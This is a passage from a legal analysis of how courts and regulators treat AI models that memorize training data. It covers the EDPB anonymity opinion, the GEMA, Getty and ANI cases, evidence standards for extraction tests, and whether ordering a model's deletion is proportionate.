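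Proving that the model had unlearned the data would therefore be no defense to such an order. If the firm trained on A's merger file without permission, a regulator that followed the FTC's approach could make the firm delete the model even after the expert had found nothing.

Deletion also removes the need to measure what a model has retained, since a deleted model can't leak anything. But somebody still has to find every copy and every model made from the original. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, which has the same weakness as the certificates a screened lawyer signs under the ABA's rule.

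### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. It does not cover a model that contains no personal data, so developers would like to treat their models as anonymous. Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, when developers may do so.

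In Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are both "insignificant": that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that a user could obtain such data through prompts, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. There are more of these for a model on the open internet than for one that only a company's staff can use.

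The developer has to document its case. The opinion mentions records of how the developer selected and filtered the data, what it did during training to make people harder to identify, and how the model performed against attacks such as membership inference, reconstruction and regurgitation of training text. If the documents don't show that the measures worked, the authority may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A developer that never ran the tests is in the same position as the Canadian firm that built no verifiable screen.

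The opinion gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant". As calculated earlier, a model that gives 1,000 clean answers could still leak about 300 times in 100,000 similar queries, which is hard to call insignificant for a public chatbot. To meet the standard, a developer needs far more clean answers or a different kind of evidence.

The EDPB also concluded that if a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully but can show that the model is now anonymous, the breach should not affect the model's later use. This is the closest a regulator has come to accepting that such proof can cure taint. However, the opinion doesn't endorse any particular unlearning method, and the developer can still face a penalty for the original breach.

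If the model isn't anonymous, the authority can fine the developer, restrict the use of the data or order the developer to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, it may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. It may consider whether the developer could fix the problem another way, for example by retraining.

These rules would help A only in part. The emails in the merger file contain personal data about the executives who wrote them, but A's ceiling price is a company secret and usually not personal data. A model could therefore be anonymous under the GDPR and still reveal the price to B's lawyers.

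The Hamburg data protection authority had taken a much more permissive view in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only mathematical relationships between them. On this view, storing a model doesn't count as processing personal data, and unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful to use the model. According to the authority, people can exercise their rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs, but can't demand that a developer correct or erase the model itself.

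The EDPB's approach of examining each model fits the evidence better than a single rule for all language models. The medical model that Li and colleagues tested, for example, revealed sensitive details about patients' lives. Hamburg was right that a correct output doesn't always show that a model has stored someone's data, since the output may be a guess. It also had a fair point that some extraction attacks take more effort than anyone is likely to make, but neither point supports a rule that covers every model.

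Enforcement has so far concentrated on how developers obtain and use data. In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign, but not to delete or retrain a model. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it. In April 2025, Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry into X's use of public posts to train its Grok models.

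### Song lyrics in the weights

In November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich gave the clearest ruling that a model's weights can contain a copy. GEMA, which manages the rights of songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, and the court found that the models behind ChatGPT had memorized them.

GEMA's testers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics and compared its answers with the originals. They had excluded its online search, so it could not have fetched the words from a website. The lyrics had been in the training data, and the court thought they were too long and complex for ChatGPT to have produced them by chance, as PwC's *LG München* reports. According to the headnotes of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), such a comparison can be enough to convince a court if the prompts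 are simple. German civil judges must normally be certain enough to silence reasonable doubt, a stricter standard than "more likely than not".

The court did not use matched controls. This was reasonable for a long lyric, but copying the method for a secret as short as A's ceiling price would be a mistake.

The court then held that memorization is a reproduction under German copyright law, because the lyrics are physically fixed in the weights, even though people can perceive them only indirectly, by prompting the model. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* adds that OpenAI must disclose information about its use of the lyrics, and that the court left the amount of damages for later. The case is pending before the Higher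 Regional Court of Munich, so the ruling isn't final.

OpenAI can't delete nine lyrics from a model as it would delete files. It could retrain the model, try to unlearn the lyrics or keep the weights outside Germany. If it chose unlearning and GEMA said the lyrics were still in the model, a court enforcing the order would have to decide what counts as removal, which could lead to a first ruling on unlearning.

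The same court ruled against the music generator Suno on July 31, 2026, in a case about six well-known songs that were undisputedly in its training data. In LG München I (2026), GEMA's testers gave the software each song's original words, its title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", but nothing about the melody, harmony or arrangement. The software returned recordings that GEMA considered copies of the music. MoFo's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court again treated memorization in the model as reproduction, and refused to apply the copyright exception for text and data mining.

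GEMA's way of choosing the recordings deserves more attention than the simplicity of the prompts. Its testers entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and between 4 and 14 times for the others. Each prompt produced two recordings, and GEMA chose the most striking example for each song. Suppose that 1% of recordings would resemble the original by coincidence. In 352 recordings, the chance of at least one such coincidence is

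$$1-0.99^{352}\approx 97\%$$

GEMA said that the other recordings also infringed, which would largely answer this objection. The usual control would be to run the same number of prompts with lyrics from songs released after the model was trained, and select the closest match in the same way. An expert who tests the firm's model should likewise report every attempt.

The Suno judgment bars the company from storing the songs in Germany as parameters of its models, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also covers copying for training in the United States. Suno must pay damages and disclose how much it used several of the songs and what it earned. The court did not order Suno to delete or retrain its models.

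### A British claim without a stored copy

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in England and lost on the main copyright point a week before the first Munich ruling. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It then argued that the weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

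Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that it must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. Getty argued that making the model would have infringed copyright if it had happened in Britain, but didn't contend that the weights stored its photographs, so the ruling is poor evidence about whether weights can contain a copy. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on what counts as an infringing copy.

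Getty won a limited part of its trademark claim because some early versions of the software had produced images with Getty's watermark. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) note in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that Getty obtained watermarks with prompts that copied the exact grammar and structure of its real captions. Such prompts supply some of the information the tester is looking for, so the result is weaker evidence of what ordinary users will see.

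### Articles that a model could not have memorized

The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi for training on its articles and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. In July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal refused to issue an injunction before trial.

In *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI Opco LLC* (2026), ANI gave the Delhi High Court nine examples of ChatGPT's answers to show memorization. The articles the court listed were published between August 9 and September 30, 2024, but the two models' training had ended in April 2022 and April 2024. Since the models couldn't have memorized these articles in training, the court concluded that ChatGPT had probably fetched them from ANI's website.

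The articles ANI submitted would have made good matched controls. With the search function off, ANI could have tested whether the models continued older articles of the same kind much more accurately than these, but it did not.

Bansal also distinguished the Munich lyrics case because GEMA had used ordinary prompts, while ANI had written detailed, repeated prompts and asked for text "exactly", which he called adversarial. Even so, the answers weren't substantially similar to ANI's articles as a whole. Under the Indian precedent he applied, a copyright owner must ultimately prove infringement by "clear and cogent evidence".

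Ordinary prompts matter in copyright because they show what the public will receive, but they matter less for confidential data. If B's lawyers can get A's ceiling price by asking ten times for the exact figure, it doesn't help A that an ordinary prompt would not have revealed it. Comparing whole works also fails to protect A, because an answer could omit almost all of the merger file and still contain the one figure B wants.

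The judge also relied on an American case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, in which novelists sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make the models regurgitate the plaintiffs' books, and got no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any book. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 words and punctuation marks in 60% of tests of the model that regurgitated most. The American judge thought Meta's "mitigations", which trained the models not to output memorized text, appeared to have worked.

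That finding is probably the closest a court has come to crediting a developer's efforts to make a model forget. But the mitigations were a form of suppression, and the judge considered what users could read, not what the weights held. It also covers only those plaintiffs' books, and Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some other books far more heavily.

Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* stresses that the Delhi ruling is provisional and leaves memorization for trial. The judge held that storing ANI's articles during training was a reproduction, even if temporary, but that India's fair dealing exception covered it. Bar and Bench's *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief* reports that ANI has appealed the refusal of an injunction. OpenAI has also appealed, asking the court to rule that Indian copyright law can't cover training on foreign servers. The court was due to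 hear OpenAI's appeal on December 5, 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026).

### Whether memorization is copying

Haviv and colleagues think the Munich court and many researchers have confused memorization, a technical property of a model, with copying, a legal concept that depends on whether someone can perceive or reproduce the work. Their example is an encrypted PDF that nobody has the key to. It contains all the information in the original but arguably isn't a copy, because nobody can read it.

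Haviv and colleagues also argue that a PDF reader reproduces a document reliably for anyone, whereas an extraction attack is unreliable and often starts with part of the text or knowledge of the training data. A hard drive that holds an intact file differs from one on which somebody could reconstruct a deleted file with effort and outside knowledge, but recovering the file doesn't show which kind of drive it came from. They would therefore have courts focus on a model's outputs and how much the user contributed to them.

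The objection works well against weak evidence, such as a 50-token match from a prompt that already contains half the passage. It is much less convincing when a model produces a whole novel from a short snippet, because the snippet doesn't contain the rest of the book. Giving the same prompt to a clean model would also show how much the prompt contributed.

Sag argues in *The Fallacy of Compression* that memorization is uneven and hard to predict, so proof that a model memorized one work isn't proof that it memorized the rest. He is answering some critics who compare a model to an MP3 file, which stores a compressed version of every song in a predictable way. He is right, and the same reasoning applies to negative results. A failed attempt to extract the merger lawyers' memo wouldn't show that the model hadn't memorized the board paper.

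For A, the more important difference is between copyright and confidentiality. Copyright protects only the way somebody expresses a fact, whereas confidentiality protects the fact itself. A model that recites a published song may infringe copyright without revealing anything confidential. If the firm's model reveals to B's lawyers, in different wording, that A would have paid $340 million, it gives away the secret without copying any protected expression. A copyright ruling that a model holds no copy therefore doesn't establish that the model is free of confidential information.

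### Which tests a judge will hear

Parties have begun to dispute whether experts on memorization may testify. In August 2026, a group of authors in a California copyright case asked a federal judge not to exclude their expert, who had concluded that a model memorized their works and styles. They argued that his use of a language model to assess the test results was no reason to exclude him, and that he easily met the low standard for admissibility (Mealey's *Authors*, 2026).

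American federal courts admit expert evidence if the side offering it shows that, more likely than not, the method is reliable and the expert applied it reliably. Using a language model to grade answers shouldn't automatically fail this test, because an expert can't read 100,000 answers herself. But she has to show how often the model's grades are wrong. In Gupta and colleagues' study, a human disagreed with the grading model in three of ten cases.

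The expert should have people check a random sample of the scores without knowing which model produced each answer. She should also use the judge model to score answers from a model that was not trained on the text. She may not need a language model to measure verbatim copying, since ordinary software can count matching words. A model can imitate an author's style after training on other writers or reviews, so a high style-similarity score is weak evidence that it memorized any particular book.

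### Trade secrets and court orders about documents

A trade-secret case would fit the merger dispute better than a copyright case, because it concerns the information itself. In the United States, the owner must prove that the information was secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. A court can then order measures to prevent further use, which could plausibly include deleting a model.

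A lawsuit in Delaware may test this. The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents companies' in-house lawyers, alleges that a competitor trained an AI tool called Lloyd on its proprietary materials. According to Law360's *In-House Atty Org. Says Rival Ripped Off Data For AI Tool*, it also alleges that the competitor publicly demonstrated that people could access those materials through Lloyd. Even if they could, that wouldn't prove Lloyd was trained on the materials, because it may be retrieving them from a searchable store, as ChatGPT probably did with ANI's articles. If so, the competitor could delete them from the store without changing the model's weights.

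Courts also control confidential material through protective orders, which limit what each side may do with the documents it receives in a lawsuit. AI terms have become common enough in intellectual property cases that *How To Structure Protective Order AI Provisions In IP Disputes*, by Stephens and Tabbut, surveys them and recommends wording. The orders in the Colorado and Kansas cases described earlier were meant to prevent taint by keeping documents out of training, or by requiring a party to be able to delete them from its tool. They did not set a test for showing that a model had lost what it learned. If a party trains a model in breach of such an order, the judge will have little precedent for choosing a remedy.

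No trade-secret ruling or protective order appears to have required anyone to retrain a language model or make it unlearn something. As of December 2026, no court appears to have accepted unlearning as a cure, but none has rejected good evidence of it. In the main cases, the developers had no reason to claim they had removed the work, because they denied that the model held it or defended their right to train on it.

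| Decision | Who had to prove what | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC settlements with Everalbum, WW and Edmodo (2021–2023) | The FTC alleged that the companies had misused data; no trial | How the companies obtained and used the data | Delete the data and the models built on them |
| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 | Developer: the likelihood of obtaining personal data is insignificant | Documentation, including attack tests | If unproved, measures up to deletion, subject to proportionality |
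| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Munich, 2025) | GEMA: the models memorized nine lyrics | Lyrics matched to answers to simple prompts, without online search | Ban on reproduction and on storage in Germany; disclosure and damages |
| *GEMA v. Suno* (Munich, 2026) | GEMA: the models memorized six songs | Selected recordings from repeated prompts | Ban on storage in Germany and on copying for training; disclosure and damages |
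| *Getty v. Stability AI* (England, 2025) | Getty: the weights are an infringing copy | No contention that the weights stored the photographs | None on this claim |
| *ANI v. OpenAI* (Delhi, 2026) | ANI: a provisional case of copying | Answers about articles published after training | Injunction refused; memorization left for trial |

### The cost of deleting a model

Copyright owners could also ask courts to order a model's destruction if judges decide that it contains copies of their books. The developer might then have to train a new model from scratch. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Stability AI and Meta, told The Atlantic (*AI's Memorization Crisis*, 2026) that he isn't sure whether a model contains a copy of a book or only instructions for making one. In a 2025 settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and to destroy the pirated book files it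 had downloaded, but not its models.

The main argument for deletion is deterrence. A company that can keep its model after being caught and paying a modest fine may treat the fine as the price of the data. The threat of deletion gives the company more to lose, even when nobody can prove that the model memorized anything. Deletion also doesn't require the victim to put a value on the data.

When a court or regulator orders a model deleted, the size of the penalty depends on what the model cost to build, which may have little to do with how serious the wrong was. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a model, and 0.01% of its training data was wrongly obtained. In proportion, that data accounts for $10,000 of the cost. If the developer has a 5% chance of getting caught, a penalty above $200,000 would make taking the data unprofitable on average. Deletion would cost the developer $100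 million, 500 times as much. Dalvin Chien, a lawyer quoted by de Leon, says deletion was more practical when models were simpler and cheaper to rebuild.

This calculation probably undervalues some data, since a small set of rare medical records can be worth far more to a developer than the same amount of web text. It also assumes that the developer knew what it was taking. Deterrence does little good if a contractor slipped ten stolen documents into a dataset of trillions of tokens. A very harsh penalty may also discourage developers from keeping good training records, because those records would be evidence against them.

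Deletion also harms people who did nothing wrong. Bansal refused ANI's injunction partly because it would hurt millions of ChatGPT users in India. OpenAI had argued that ANI's articles were a minuscule part of its training data. Bansal also noted that ANI had offered OpenAI a license for $7.5 million, so money could compensate ANI if it won at trial. That reasoning fits a business that sells its articles, but A never offered its ceiling price to anyone, and damages are a poor remedy for losing a secret when the leak may be impossible to trace.

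When training data is confidential, a court should judge whether a remedy is proportionate by comparing its cost with the harm it would prevent, not by the data's share of the training set. The ceiling price is a handful of tokens in a file of thousands of pages, and leaking it would be just as damaging if the dataset were a million times larger. Suppose a leak would cost A $20 million and the firm's model has a 5% chance of causing one. The expected loss is $1 million, while repeating the fine-tuning without A's file costs about $200,000. Making the firm delete the model and start again from its general model is clearly proportionate.

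The same expected loss would justify keeping a $100 million model away from B's lawyers, freezing it so that further training can't expose the secret, and leaving A's data out of the next version, but it wouldn't justify destroying the model. If the weights are already public, neither these measures nor an order to delete only the developer's own copy would protect A. A court or regulator that also wants to punish the developer can base a fine on how the developer got the data.
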